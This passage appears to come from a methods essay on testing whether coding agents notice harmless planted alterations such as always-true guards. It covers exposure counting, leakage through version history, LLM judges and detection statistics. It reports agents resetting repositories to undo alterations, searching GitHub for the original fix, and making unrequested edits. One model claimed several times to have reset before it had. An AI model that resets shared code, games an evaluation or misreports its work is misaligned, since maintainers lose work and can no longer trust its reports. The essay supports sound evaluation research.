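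| File | Altered lines | Text returned to the model | Altered lines displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fees.py` | 22, 58, 90, 117, 160 | whole file requested, but the scaffold cuts lines 71 to 130 | 22, 58, 160 |
| `cart.py` | 41, 233, 305, 512 | lines 200 to 260 | 233 |
| `orders.py` | 77, 140, 388 | lines 1 to 60, then a search hit on line 140 | 140 |

The other 28 sites are in files the agent doesn't open, and none of them turns up in a search. The model has therefore seen 5 of the 40 sites, although counting every site in an opened file would give 12.

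If the agent remarks on one site, the rate is 1 in 40, 1 in 12 or 1 in 5, depending on the denominator. Only 1 in 5 describes how the agent responded to what it saw. The detection rate counts runs rather than sites, so this whole trajectory would count as one run with exposure.

It also matters which altered sites the model has seen. Suppose line 160 of `fees.py` has an always-true guard and the other four displayed sites have swapped comparisons. If the scaffold had also cut lines 131 to 180, the run would still count as one with exposure, but the agent would have seen only alterations it had no reason to mention.

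### Leakage through version history

If a tester commits the alterations to the repository, `git show` displays them all together, next to the original lines, so an agent can find them without reading the source closely. In one run, an agent found the alterations in the latest commit and undid them. Leaving them uncommitted would be worse, because the agent would see them whenever it ran `git diff` to check its own patch.

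Benchmark builders already clean version history for another reason: it may contain the real fix. Superconductor, a software vendor, describes a cleanup that keeps the history up to the task's starting commit. It removes remote links and other references, clears Git's reflog, and deletes commits that no remaining reference can reach. The company also blocks direct web access because it found an agent searching GitHub for the original fix.

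This cleanup would not be enough for altered code. The history before the starting commit contains the original source, so the agent could compare any file with its previous version. `git blame`, which shows the commit that last changed each line, would also mark the altered lines as new.

The simplest remedy is to build the variant outside the agent's environment, delete the history, and create a new repository with the altered code as its only commit. Every line then appears to be the same age. The tester should do the same to the unaltered repository so that the agent has no access to the history in either group of runs. Some Python projects calculate their version number from Git tags, so the tester may need to recreate a tag to keep the installation working. An unaltered copy of the project among the installed packages would also reveal the changes.

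Deleting the history removes information that developers normally use to understand a bug. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, argues that not every evaluation should remove it, because some are meant to test how well agents use the context of a real project. A tester who wants to keep the history could apply the same alterations to every earlier commit, so that the guard seems to have been there for years. This takes more work because the sampler would have to make the same choice at the same site in each version.

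A third possibility is to leave the history as it is and log Git commands separately. If an agent first calls a guard strange and then checks when it was added, it read the code closely before turning to the history. If it runs `git show` at the start and finds thousands of odd edits in one commit, it has detected the alterations, but the run provides little evidence about how carefully it reads source code.

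## Deciding whether the agent noticed

After checking the log to confirm that an altered line reached the model, the experimenter has to decide whether the agent registered that line as unusual. The agent may say so during the run, act on it, or say so when asked afterwards. With an open model, the experimenter can also examine the model's internal computation. All four kinds of evidence miss some cases of noticing and can suggest noticing that didn't happen.

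### Remarks during the run

The clearest evidence that an agent noticed is a remark that identifies the altered code and calls it strange, such as "line 160 checks `4 > 1`, which is always true". The tester can confirm that the agent had seen the altered code before making the remark, and can compare the line with the list of alterations. A remark like "This file is messy" is much weaker evidence, because an agent might say that about the original file too.

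The tester should decide what counts as noticing before reading any runs. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) studies coding agents that encounter malicious code planted in a repository. It counts an alert if the agent explicitly flags the planted content as suspicious, warns the user, or refuses to carry out the instruction, and it records separately whether the attack worked. A similar rule for guards could require the agent to quote or locate the condition and call it redundant, always true or odd. This rule would probably miss more cases of noticing than the original, since an agent has less reason to mention a harmless guard than malicious code.

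Testers also miss some cases where the agent noticed the altered code, because some providers return only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none of it.

An agent's remarks can also be wrong. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a collection of agent hallucinations, includes a coding agent that tried to get rid of rows of zeros in a program's output. The zeros and the warnings remained after its change, but the agent wrote that all samples now had non-zero probabilities and that the issue was resolved. An agent could similarly misread a guard and say that `4 > 1` is always false. That would still count as detection because the agent noticed that the condition was unusual, but the tester should record the mistake.

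### Actions

An agent that finds a guard suspicious may run `git blame` on that line, evaluate the condition in a Python shell, or delete the guard. These actions can show that the agent noticed the guard even if it never said so.

These actions can also have causes other than noticing the change. An agent that rewrites a whole function may leave the guard out without having thought about it, and many agents check the commit history out of habit. Runs on the unaltered code show how common that habit is. If agents run `git blame` in 10% of unaltered runs and 12% of altered ones, most of the agents that ran it on altered code would have done so anyway.

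Broader measures of behaviour have the same problem. Drăgoi found that both his agents tended to explore the codebase more after the transformations. But an agent may explore more because its searches find less, and a difference between group averages doesn't show in which runs the agent noticed something.

An agent's actions and remarks can diverge. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gave six models multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, and made one tool call go wrong partway through. The models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model and an ordinary model from the same family. The reasoning models were 9.3 percentage points less likely than the ordinary ones to treat the fault as a problem, but 10.4 points more likely to change their plan.

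The reasoning models may have noticed more than they said, but Kraishan counts a change of plan whenever the next action uses a different tool or different arguments. An agent that accepts a wrong value and moves on to the next step would also meet that definition. For altered code, the tester needs to look for actions that make little sense unless the agent found the line odd. Evaluating `4 > 1` in a shell is one of the few good candidates.

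### Questions after the run

A tester could also ask the agent, after it finishes, whether any of the code looked odd. The question gives the agent a reason to mention things unrelated to the bug.

Asking the agent later whether it noticed the guard can give a wrong answer, because the model has no memory of the run apart from the text in its context. It answers by rereading that text, so it may discover the guard only then. If the scaffold has dropped old tool outputs, an agent that noticed the guard at step 8 may answer no at step 40. In OpenCode, the main agent may never have received the line, because a subagent read it.

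Asking "Did you see the always-true condition in `fees.py`?" gives the answer away, so an open question that asks for a file and line is better. The tester should put the same question to agents after unaltered runs to see how many report something there too. To learn what the agent had noticed at a particular step, the tester can save the context at that point and question a copy, which leaves the original run undisturbed. However, the copy gets a second look at the text, so it may notice something the agent had missed.

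Agents also make mistakes when they describe their own work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorted the false claims in agents' work reports by type. Misreported actions, quantities and check results made up 13.3% of the false claims, but this figure doesn't measure how often an agent's account is wrong. In one case, an agent added four files to a list of six pending tasks and reported that the list had grown from 6 to 14.

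### Attention weights

When a language model produces a token, each of its attention heads assigns weights to the earlier tokens. The weights in each head add up to 1 and determine how much each earlier token contributes to that head's output. A high weight on a guard does not necessarily mean that the model noticed it.

*Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) comes closest to testing this, although its aim was to improve performance. In its experiments, four open models read short Java programs and predicted whether a given check on the program's output would hold. Some programs were unaltered, and others had new names, dead code, restructured control flow or indirect calls.

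The team then changed the models' attention directly. A program analysis picked out the statements that connect the input to the output, and each token k received a relevance p(k). In about a quarter of the heads in some late layers, the team replaced the attention weight A(k) with a new one proportional to

A(k) · (p(k) + ε)^β

where β sets the strength and ε is a tiny constant. Suppose that a head puts 0.6 of its weight on a piece of dead code and 0.4 on a relevant statement, with relevances of 0.1 and 0.9. With β = 0.5, the new weights are about 0.33 and 0.67.

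Steering worked well in several settings. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 76.5% of the questions with the original programs and 64.0% with the altered ones. Steering raised its accuracy on the altered programs to 77.4%, while telling it in the prompt to focus on the same statements raised it only to 73.0%.

A smaller test used always-true guards with a decoy in the other branch, for example:

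```java
if ((x*x+x)%2==0) realCode(); else decoy();
```

The condition holds for every integer, because x² + x is the product of two consecutive integers, one of which is even. Accuracy was 73.75% on the original programs, 63.75% with the guards, and 71.25% with guards and steering. The test had only 20 programs with such guards, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

These results are good evidence that attention affects how well a model handles altered code, but they don't show whether the model noticed the alterations. Rong and colleagues compared the attention weights on all the code with those on the instructions. They found that many heads in the last four layers shifted towards the code when it was obfuscated, mainly in cases the model got right. We can't tell from this comparison whether a head attended to the guard or to the ordinary code around it.

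A direct measurement of the weight on the guard would also be hard to interpret. The model might give the guard a high weight while working out which branch to take, without noticing that the condition was out of place. A low weight in a late layer could be misleading because earlier layers may already have copied the relevant information to other tokens.

A model can also attend to a statement without mentioning it in its explanation. In correct steered runs that included an explanation, the model mentioned only 26.2% of the statements the team had steered it towards. So even if an experimenter knows that a statement received extra attention, its absence from the explanation is weak evidence that the model didn't notice it.

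Researchers could look for a better internal signal by training a classifier on a model's activations to separate guards from ordinary conditions. They would probably find one, because a language model computes how likely each next token is, and `if 4 > 1` is unlikely in ordinary code. The activations may therefore contain some trace of this oddness every time the model reads the guard. It would be harder to show that the trace affects what the agent later says or does. Testers also can't use any of these methods on Claude Opus 4.5, since Anthropic doesn't give outside users access to the model's weights or activations.

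### Counting detections and false alarms

For most agents, then, the count has to rely on remarks and unambiguous actions. The detection rate is

detection rate = runs with detection / runs with exposure

Suppose a tester runs an agent 100 times on variants with an always-true guard. The guard's condition appears in a tool output in 60 runs, and in 18 of those the agent remarks on it. The detection rate is 18/60, or 30%. Dividing by all 100 runs would wrongly give 18%.

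The tester also needs runs on the original repository, limited to those that displayed the same code without the guard. Suppose that there are 60 of these, and in 3 the agent calls the code odd anyway. That is a false-alarm rate of 5%. (Blaming a harmless alteration for the bug is also a false alarm, but this comparison can't measure it, because the unaltered runs contain no alteration.)

| | Altered | Unaltered |
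|---|---|---|
| Runs that displayed the code | 60 | 60 |
| Runs in which the agent called it odd | 18 | 3 |
| Rate | 30% | 5% |
| 95% interval | 20% to 43% | 2% to 14% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula. For an observed share p in n runs, with z = 1.96, the limits are

( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

The Wilson interval is more reliable than the textbook "p plus or minus two standard errors" when the share is near 0 or 1. Newcombe's method, which Mahmud and colleagues use for differences in the resolve rate on single tasks, combines two Wilson intervals. Here it gives an interval of 12 to 38 percentage points for the difference between the two rates.

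Some of the 18 remarks may be of the kind that the agent makes about any code. If false alarms occur independently of real noticing, the observed rate is d = q + (1 − q)f, where q is the rate of real detection and f the false-alarm rate. Solving for q gives

q = (d − f) / (1 − f)

which is 26% in this example. The correction is small because f is small.

In Kraishan's experiment, agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible but wrong value. But they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials without any injected fault, partly because the simulated services produce real errors, such as failed logins. Under the same assumption as before, correcting for these reports lowers the rate for wrong values to about 44%.

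Kraishan also correctly excludes trials where the fault could not matter from the detection rate. A fault that removes a tool matters only if the agent calls that tool, which happened in 71% of the relevant trials. Counting the other 29% as failures to notice would have lowered a detection rate of 90% to 64%.

These are the closest counted rates to those a guard experiment would produce, but they can't replace that experiment's results. An agent has more reason to question a number that is 40% too high, which can ruin its work, than a guard like `4 > 1`, which it can safely ignore.

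An interval like 20% to 43% can be misleadingly narrow because runs on the same task resemble each other. If the 60 runs come from six tasks with ten runs each, and the correlation within a task is 0.2, they carry about as much information as 21 independent runs. The interval then widens to about 15% to 51%. Kraishan dealt with this by resampling whole tasks instead of single trials.

The number of guards an agent sees also varies. Suppose an agent has an independent 10% chance of remarking on each guard it sees. It will remark on the guard in 10% of runs where it sees one, and on at least one guard in 41% of runs where it sees five. Two equally attentive agents can therefore have very different detection rates because one reads more code. The tester should either plant a single guard or report how many the agent saw.

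The detection rate also needs an interval when the agent never remarks on the change. If the true rate is p, the chance of 20 runs with no remark is (1 − p)²⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 14%, so 0 detections in 20 runs are still consistent with a true rate as high as 14%. To lower that limit to 5%, the tester would need 59 runs in which the agent saw the altered code and didn't remark on it.

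### What Mahmud and colleagues saw

Mahmud and colleagues did not count detections, but they describe what they saw in an appendix to the first version of their paper, released as *A Jagged Frontier*. Whether agents detected the alterations varied a great deal, even among those that opened altered code repeatedly. The team judged double negation easier to miss than some other alterations.

When Claude Opus 4.5 worked in mini-SWE agent on the browser qutebrowser, it noticed the complicated conditions that the always-true guards had introduced. In the same scaffold on Requests, a Python library for web requests, it accessed altered code several times but never acknowledged any alteration. The team mentions the guard as one of the things the model passed over.

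This difference may not mean much. The guards on qutebrowser may have been more elaborate or closer to the bug. Chance could also explain the difference, since the team sampled all four models at temperature 1.0, which leaves plenty of randomness in their output. If Opus had a 50% chance of remarking on a guard in either project, two runs would differ half the time.

The 20 hand-picked trajectories can't provide a detection rate. To find the eight in which the alterations seemed to have interfered, the team started with 115 failed runs on altered repositories. For each run, a language model received the log of alterations and a condensed trajectory, and predicted whether the alterations had contributed to the failure. It relied partly on passages where altered code appeared in tool outputs or the agent's reasoning. A person then picked eight runs from the results. A procedure like this favours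 runs in which the agent reacted visibly, so the selection may have favoured detections.

The observation about double negation is a reasonable hypothesis, but it still needs to be tested by counting detections. A tester could plant a guard at a given site in some runs and a double negation at the same site in others. If the true detection rates were 30% and 10%, about 62 runs with exposure in each group would give an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. If exposure occurred in 60% of runs, each group would need a little over 100 runs, which is few compared with the 17,280 runs in the main study.

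### What silence can mean

Experiments support treating an agent's silence after exposure to altered code as ambiguous, because they show that language models often don't mention things that affected them. Kraishan cites two such results. Turpin et al. showed that a model's written reasoning can justify an answer that really came from a cue in the prompt, without mentioning the cue. In 2025, Chen et al. at Anthropic found the same in reasoning models, which mentioned the hints that had influenced them only part of the time.

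Experiments of this kind compare a model's answers to the same questions with and without a hint. Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question. When the prompt adds that a professor favours C, the model answers C and gives chemical reasons without mentioning the professor. If this happens reliably over many questions, the hint must be changing the answers, even though the model's written reasoning doesn't mention it.

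The result doesn't transfer perfectly to altered code, because a hint can influence a model that never registers it as unusual, and an agent can register a guard as unusual but behave no differently. But if models don't mention things that changed their answers, we should expect them to leave out a harmless guard at least as readily.

An agent's silence about a change is more informative when the change would mislead it. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) removed, added or falsified information in the instructions, context and tool descriptions that agents received. They then read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed after such a change but had succeeded without it. The agent rarely questioned the altered inputs and often passed along false information without checking it. An agent that noticed the problem would have had good reason to check, so silence in these runs probably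 means that the agent missed it. The sample can't provide a general rate of noticing, because it included only failed runs, and an agent that caught the error probably went on to succeed.

With a harmless guard, the detection rate combines two separate chances. If n is the share of exposed runs in which the agent notices the guard, and m is the share of those in which it says so, then, leaving false alarms aside,

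detection rate = n × m

A detection rate of 30% could mean that the agent notices the guard in 30% of runs and always says so, or that it notices in 75% and says so in 40% of those. In the second case, the agent notices the guard in 45 of every 70 runs where it says nothing. Remarks alone can't distinguish the two cases, so the detection rate is best read as a lower limit on noticing.

One way to try to raise m is to ask the agent at the start to report anything odd, but this changes the task and may not help. Kraishan added a line telling two of the models to check each tool result, and detection didn't change. In earlier work by Sun et al., a short disclaimer in the prompt did improve detection of silent tool errors.

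Another way is to have the guard change the program's behavior in some runs. The tester could replace `if 4 > 1` with `if 4 < 1` at the same site, so that necessary code no longer runs. If agents repair the second version 90% of the time but mention the first only 30% of the time, they can evidently read such a condition when they need to, and they may sometimes have understood the first version without mentioning it. The comparison is confounded because the broken version causes test failures that lead the agent to the guard. It would work best at a site that the agent has to read closely in both cases.

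### Using a model to label the runs

Counting detections requires reading many trajectories. At 15 minutes each, the 8,640 altered runs in the main study would take 2,160 hours to read. Researchers therefore often use a language model to label the trajectories, which raises the question of how reliable its labels are.

Kraishan's judge saw one tool call, its result and what the agent said next, without knowing whether the trial contained a fault. One author labelled 100 trials by hand to check it. On the 92 that both had labelled, they agreed 85.9% of the time on whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

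κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ was 0.69, which implies a chance agreement of about 55%. That κ is decent, but roughly one label in seven is still in dispute. With only one human coder, we can't tell how often two people would have disagreed.

The judge did worse on a finer distinction. Kraishan first tried three labels: no reaction, acknowledgement, and noticing an anomaly but explaining it away. Kappa was only 0.47, and in 19 of the 32 disagreements the judge labelled as explaining away what the human had labelled an acknowledgement. This is a problem for guard experiments, because a careful agent is likely to react with "that's always true, so it doesn't matter". It seems safer to have the judge decide only whether the agent registered the oddity, and to leave the finer labels to people.

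Judges do better on narrower questions. In *PROBE* (2026), a study of how well coding agents find bugs on their own, a model decides whether a reported bug matches a known one. The model reached 99% precision and 98% recall on pairs labelled by experts. Rong and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to label six traits of written reasoning, such as whether the model tracked the program's state step by step. Its labels agreed with theirs more than 98.5% of the time on 20 samples, and people then verified its labels on 150 more.

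A judge can also report problems that don't exist. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a record of silent failures in a working agent system, describes a model that reviewed the system's output every day. The model found real problems, but because of a fault in how it sampled the output, it also reported a truncation that had never occurred.

Even a small rate of such errors matters when noticing is rare. Take a judge that catches 90% of real detections and wrongly reports one in 5% of the other runs. If agents truly remark on the guard in 30% of runs, the judge reports 30.5%, which is nearly right. If they do so in 2%, the judge reports 6.7%, and almost three quarters of its detections are false. A tester who has measured both error rates can correct for them:

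true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The estimated true rate is (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate), where sensitivity is the share of real detections that the judge catches. For the rare case, this gives (6.7 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 2%. A small error in the estimated false-positive rate would change this result a lot. If that rate were 6% instead of 5%, the true rate would be under 1%.

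A judge that sees the tool outputs may notice the guard itself and then interpret an ambiguous remark by the agent as a sign that the agent noticed it too. The tester can avoid this by showing the judge only the agent's messages and commands, and by requiring an exact quotation for every detection. A simple program can then check that the quotation occurs in the trajectory and comes after exposure. As a related precaution, Mahmud and colleagues had their model extract events from each trajectory with supporting snippets, and people reviewed the relevant parts of the raw record before the team used any example.

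People can check every detection the judge reports if there are few of them. Remarks the judge missed are harder to find, because they are scattered among the thousands of runs it labelled silent. If a person reads 100 of those runs, chosen at random, and finds no missed remarks, the true share of runs with one could still be almost 3%, which would be more than 200 out of 8,000.

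## What agents do after noticing

The 20 trajectories that Mahmud and colleagues picked and read by hand can't give rates, but they include five distinct responses to altered code.

### Avoiding the code, or blaming it

When MiniMax M2.5 worked on qutebrowser in mini-SWE agent, it avoided some core files that the transformations had changed and looked for information elsewhere in the repository. As a result, it opened more files and took longer to locate the bug. If the reviewers are right about its motive, noticing the alterations led it to read the important code less carefully. Avoiding altered files is also risky because the sampler always includes the files that the reference patch changes, so the agent may be avoiding the bug. The extra searching doesn't help a maintainer either.

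Kimi K2.5 made a worse mistake on pytest, a testing tool for Python. One of the project's unit tests failed on code containing a log message that the transformations had split in two. Kimi attributed the failure to the split string, reasoned that it hadn't made that edit, and submitted an incorrect patch without trying to fix the error.

Kimi noticed that the line was odd but didn't work out that `"shipp" + "ing fee"` and `"shipping fee"` are the same string, so the run contains both a detection and a false alarm. Its reasoning was plausible, because real repositories do contain tests that were already failing. But Kimi could have run the same test without its own patch, and a pass would have shown that the patch was at fault. The mistake may have caused Kimi to fail the task, though one run can't show that it would have succeeded on the original code.

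### Cleaning up the guards

Running in mini-SWE agent on qutebrowser, Claude Opus 4.5 reduced the guards' complicated conditions to plain true or false values, then "fixed" them in several places in its final patch. This is the best evidence of close reading among the five cases, because the agent had to work through the conditions to simplify them. The extra work took time and produced a larger patch, which Mahmud and colleagues say may also be more likely to fail.

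Most maintainers who found `if 4 > 1` in their own code would probably want it removed. The guard has no purpose, and if the agent leaves it in, the next reader will have to work out what the agent already has.

The trouble is what the clean-up does to the patch. Suppose that the issue says orders of exactly 50 should pay for shipping. In the guarded function from earlier, the minimal repair changes one line:

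```diff
     if 4 > 1 or member:
-        if member or total >= 50:
+        if member or total > 50:
             return 0
         return 5
```

If the agent also removes the guard, every line inside it moves to the left:

```diff
-    if 4 > 1 or member:
-        if member or total >= 50:
-            return 0
-        return 5
+    if member or total > 50:
+        return 0
+    return 5
```

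The repair is still one character, but it's now much harder to spot. Removing a guard from a 100-line block would produce about 200 changed lines. A reviewer can tell Git to ignore changes in spacing, but first has to realize that most of the changes are only spacing.

The agent also can't tell from the code alone why a guard is there. A developer may use it as a switch, or a program may generate the file and restore a deleted guard the next day. The safest response is usually to fix the bug, leave the guard alone and mention it in the final message. If the guard gets in the way of the repair, the agent could remove it in a separate commit.

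### Evidence on unrequested edits

The published evidence on unrequested edits concerns ordinary code, without planted semantics-preserving transformations. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) put one or two small faults into each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest possible repair for each. One function needed a one-line change, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks that none of the tests required.

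The team measured excess editing by counting the tokens a model inserted, deleted or replaced and dividing by the length of the longer version. They then subtracted the same figure for the minimal repair. The average excess was 0.195. When the prompt also asked models to "keep as much of the original code as possible", the average fell to 0.131, and the share of working repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. Three experienced developers then compared pairs of working repairs. In 94.8% of the pairs with a clear majority, the majority found the repair with less excess editing easier to review.

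Zhu and colleagues suggest that a small bug can make a model treat the code around it as suspect. An always-true guard next to the bug might well strengthen this effect, although they didn't test this. The models in their study repaired single functions and had no repository to explore.

In whole repositories, agents' patches are often much larger than the developers' own. *Refine After Generation* (2026) found that agents' patches contained on average 242% more changes than the reference patches. SWE-agent's 691% raised this average. The paper proposes a step for shrinking finished patches, which reduced the average excess to about 4% without lowering the number of resolved tasks.

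But a patch can be large without containing many needless repairs. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined successful patches that 18 models wrote in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. They divided each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, undid one block at a time, and counted the block as unneeded if the task's tests still passed.

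On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of the extra edits were to tests and 13% to documentation. About 11% of the code blocks were unneeded, slightly less than in the developers' own patches, but that comparison depends on the tests, and a stricter check favoured the developers. Of the unneeded blocks the team probed further, 89% changed the program's behaviour, for example by raising an error on a nearby input. The other 11% were duplicate checks or guards with no effect, so agents sometimes write useless guards themselves.

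The same procedure would help a tester separate clean-up from repair. If an agent removes an always-true guard, restoring it leaves the tests passing, so Goel and colleagues' method would mark the removal as unneeded. The method would fail on the second patch above, because the repair and the clean-up form a single block. The tester would have to restore the guard by hand and keep the corrected comparison.

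Maintainers reject many patches that pass the tests, but not only because of unrequested edits. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches by models from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed, even after METR adjusted for their accepting only 68% of human patches that had already been merged. Some rejected patches were verbose or ignored the project's standards, and others broke unrelated code. METR didn't measure how many rejections were due to unrequested clean-up.

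### Recognizing a problem and acting on it

How an agent responds to something it notices depends heavily on how it interprets its task. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) took 200 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, applied the correct fix to each repository, and then gave agents the reports. The agents should have left the code alone, but they changed it in 35% to 65% of cases, not counting edits to tests, comments and documentation.

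The team had a language model label the behaviour of one agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, from its tool calls and their output. Of the runs with needless edits, 87.1% included a fix for something other than the reported issue, and 47.1% included an edit that left the program's behaviour unchanged, such as removing a guard. The 47.1% may be too high, because the labelling model used this label more often than people did.

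One prompt told the agent to reproduce the bug and then fix it. Another added that if the bug was absent, the agent should report this and change nothing.

| Instruction | Recognized that the bug was already fixed | Left the code alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce, then fix | 79.5% | 65.5% |
| Reproduce, then fix or report | 81.0% | 80.5% |

The agent recognized the situation about equally often under both prompts, but the second prompt made it much more likely to hold back. In a guard experiment, an agent could likewise notice equally many guards under two prompts but remove many under one and few under the other. The number of guards it removes is therefore a poor measure of how many it noticed.

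Telling agents to hold back can also make them leave real faults unfixed. Gloaguen and colleagues also tested 150 repositories that contained a faulty fix. Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code alone in 70.7% of cases with no added instruction, and in 81.3% when instructed to fix or report. An agent told to ignore odd code might likewise ignore a real fault.

### Resetting the repository

In another case from qutebrowser, MiniMax in mini-SWE agent checked the commit history and found that the latest commit had added the alterations. It removed them all by restoring the repository to its earlier state before making its final changes. MiniMax clearly recognized the alterations as a group, but finding them through the history is weak evidence that it read the code closely.

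A reset takes the agent little effort, but in a real project it could do serious damage, because the latest commit may contain a colleague's work. If someone had filled a codebase with pointless conditions, the maintainer would want to hear about it and decide what to undo.

While working on the plotting library Matplotlib in OpenCode, Qwen 3.6-27B also decided to reset after detecting alterations. It claimed several times to have done so before it actually did. We can't tell from the published description whether it ran no command or ran one that had no effect. For instance, a plain `git reset --hard` leaves the alterations in place if they are in the latest commit. Either way, the false claims would mislead a maintainer about which code the agent was working on.

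In Gloaguen and colleagues' main setting, where the latest commit already contained the fix, Sonnet 4.6 checked the commit history in about 105 of the 200 runs. It did so in 63.8% of the runs in which it left the code unchanged and 31.4% of the others. The share may be lower for bugs that are still present, because an agent that can't reproduce a reported bug has a good reason to check whether someone has already fixed it.

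### How to count a reset

After a full reset, the agent is working on the original task, so fixing the bug shows only that it can repair the original code, which the unaltered runs already measure. Mahmud and colleagues write that a reset "destroys the measurement rather than making it harder", so they capped the number of decoys.

Resets also make an agent look more robust than it is. Let p₀ be its resolve rate on the original code, pₐ its rate on code that stays altered, and r the share of altered runs with an early reset. If resets happen at random and the agent then performs as it would on the original, the measured drop is

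p₀ − [(1 − r)pₐ + r·p₀] = (1 − r)(p₀ − pₐ)

If the true drop were 10 points and the agent reset in 40% of runs, the tester would measure a drop of only 6 points. An agent that always reset would appear perfectly robust without ever repairing altered code.

Suppose that an agent resolves 80 of 100 runs on the original repository. On altered copies it resets in 15 of 100 runs and resolves 12 of those, and it resolves 60 of the other 85. The tester could treat the 15 resets in four ways:

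| Treatment of the 15 resets | Resolve rate | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Keep their actual results | 72/100 = 72% | 8 points |
| Leave them out | 60/85 = 71% | 9 points |
| Count all as failures | 60/100 = 60% | 20 points |
| Count all as successes | 75/100 = 75% | 5 points |

Excluding runs in which the agent reset the code can bias the result. Agents that read more code see more alterations and may therefore reset more often, so the remaining runs would over-represent agents that saw few of them. Drug trials have a similar problem when patients stop taking the drug, and researchers usually still analyse those patients as part of their assigned group.

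The tester should do the same and report the 72% as the result of giving the agent an altered repository, along with the number of resets. The last two rows give the limits for a different result, the score the agent would have had if it had been unable to reset. The drop would have been between 5 and 20 points, ignoring sampling error. If that range is too wide to be useful, the tester needs a set-up with no original version to restore.

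A reset still counts as a detection if it follows exposure and is clearly a response to the alterations. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026), on evaluating systems that act over many steps, recommends reporting final resolution separately from measures of the trajectory. Here that would mean separate columns for resolved tasks, detections and resets.

To identify resets, the tester should compare the files with both the original and the altered versions after every step. The agent's messages aren't enough, as Qwen's claims show, and neither are its Git commands, because agents also use them to undo their own edits. The timing of a reset also matters, because an agent that finds the bug in altered code and then resets before editing has shown that it can locate the fault there, but not that it can repair it.

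A reset can also interfere with grading. Drăgoi's software applies the agent's patch to the altered starting commit, where a patch written against the original code might not fit. Drăgoi excluded 82 of 1,960 runs because the evaluation didn't finish, sometimes because of a patch conflict, but kept 78 runs in which the code didn't compile and scored them as zero. This sensibly separates evaluation faults from agent failures. A reset is the agent's own choice, so the tester should grade the final files directly instead of excluding the run because of a conflict.

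Mahmud and colleagues don't report how many altered runs included a reset or whether they treated those runs differently. The cap evidently didn't prevent every reset, so their measured drops may be slightly too small.

### Tampering or a test

An agent that resets a repository may suspect sabotage, a bad merge or a faulty tool, or it may suspect that someone is testing it. Mahmud and colleagues report that agents sometimes recognized the code as "obfuscated", but they describe no agent that called it tampering or a test. There seems to be no published evidence that coding agents interpret harmless alterations as either.

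*Beyond the Payload* examines a related question, using planted code that tries to send a secret out of the repository's environment. In one version the malicious code is in the file itself, and in the other that file only calls a script hidden deeper in the repository. But a warning about code that steals secrets wouldn't show that an agent regards `if 4 > 1` as an attack.

A tester could investigate this by planting harmless guards in some runs and code that steals data at the same sites in others, then comparing the agent's warnings. An agent that suspects tampering has a good reason to tell the user, so a reset with no warning would be weak evidence of that suspicion. Suspicion of a test is harder to detect, because the agent may have no reason to mention it.

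## How well models judge altered code when told to inspect it

An agent that doesn't mention an always-true guard may be unable to recognize that the condition is always true, may not have examined it closely, or may have noticed it without reporting it. Asking the model directly to inspect the code separates the first explanation from the other two. If the model recognizes the guard when asked, then it failed to mention it during a bug fix because it either didn't look closely or didn't report what it noticed.

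Nobody seems to have measured both things on the same model and the same code, but the two numbers would combine in a useful way. The detection rate, as before, is n × m, the chance that the agent notices an alteration times the chance that it then says so. An agent will rarely notice in passing what it can't recognize when asked. So if a is the share of alterations it recognizes on request, n should be no larger than a, and therefore

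m ≥ detection rate / a

If the detection rate is 30% and a is 35%, the agent must be mentioning at least 86% of the alterations it notices, and it misses most of the rest because it can't recognize them. If a is 95%, the agent could be mentioning as little as 32% of what it notices, and inability to recognize alterations explains almost none of its failures to mention them.

Several studies come close to measuring *a* by giving a model a short altered program and asking a question about it. The whole program is in the prompt, so the model is certain to be exposed to the alteration.

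### Finding a fault in altered code

Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough of these tests in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* They started with 150 LeetCode programming problems, each with a description, a correct Python solution and a set of tests. They then made faulty versions of each solution, each with one small fault, such as a minus for a plus, an `or` for an `and`, a wrong variable, a number off by one, or a constant in place of a returned result. They kept a fault only if it made a test fail, which left 610 faulty programs based on 144 solutions.

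They then rewrote every faulty program with five fixed recipes and obtained 3,022 altered programs. The last column of the table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the agents had no tools.

| Recipe | Main changes | Median growth in lines | Change for Luna 6 / Qwen 3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename | single letters for variable names | 0% | 1.0 or less |
| State and literals | `(7 - 7)` for `0`, split expressions | 71% | 1.0 or less |
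| Distractors | always-true guards, dead code, useless comments, split expressions | 400% | 1.0 or less |
| Control flow | hand-written iterator loops, double negations, dead code, split expressions | 169% | −2.1 / −2.4 |
| Maximal mix | 14 steps that combine these operations, plus extracted helper functions | 450% | −3.8 / −2.1 |

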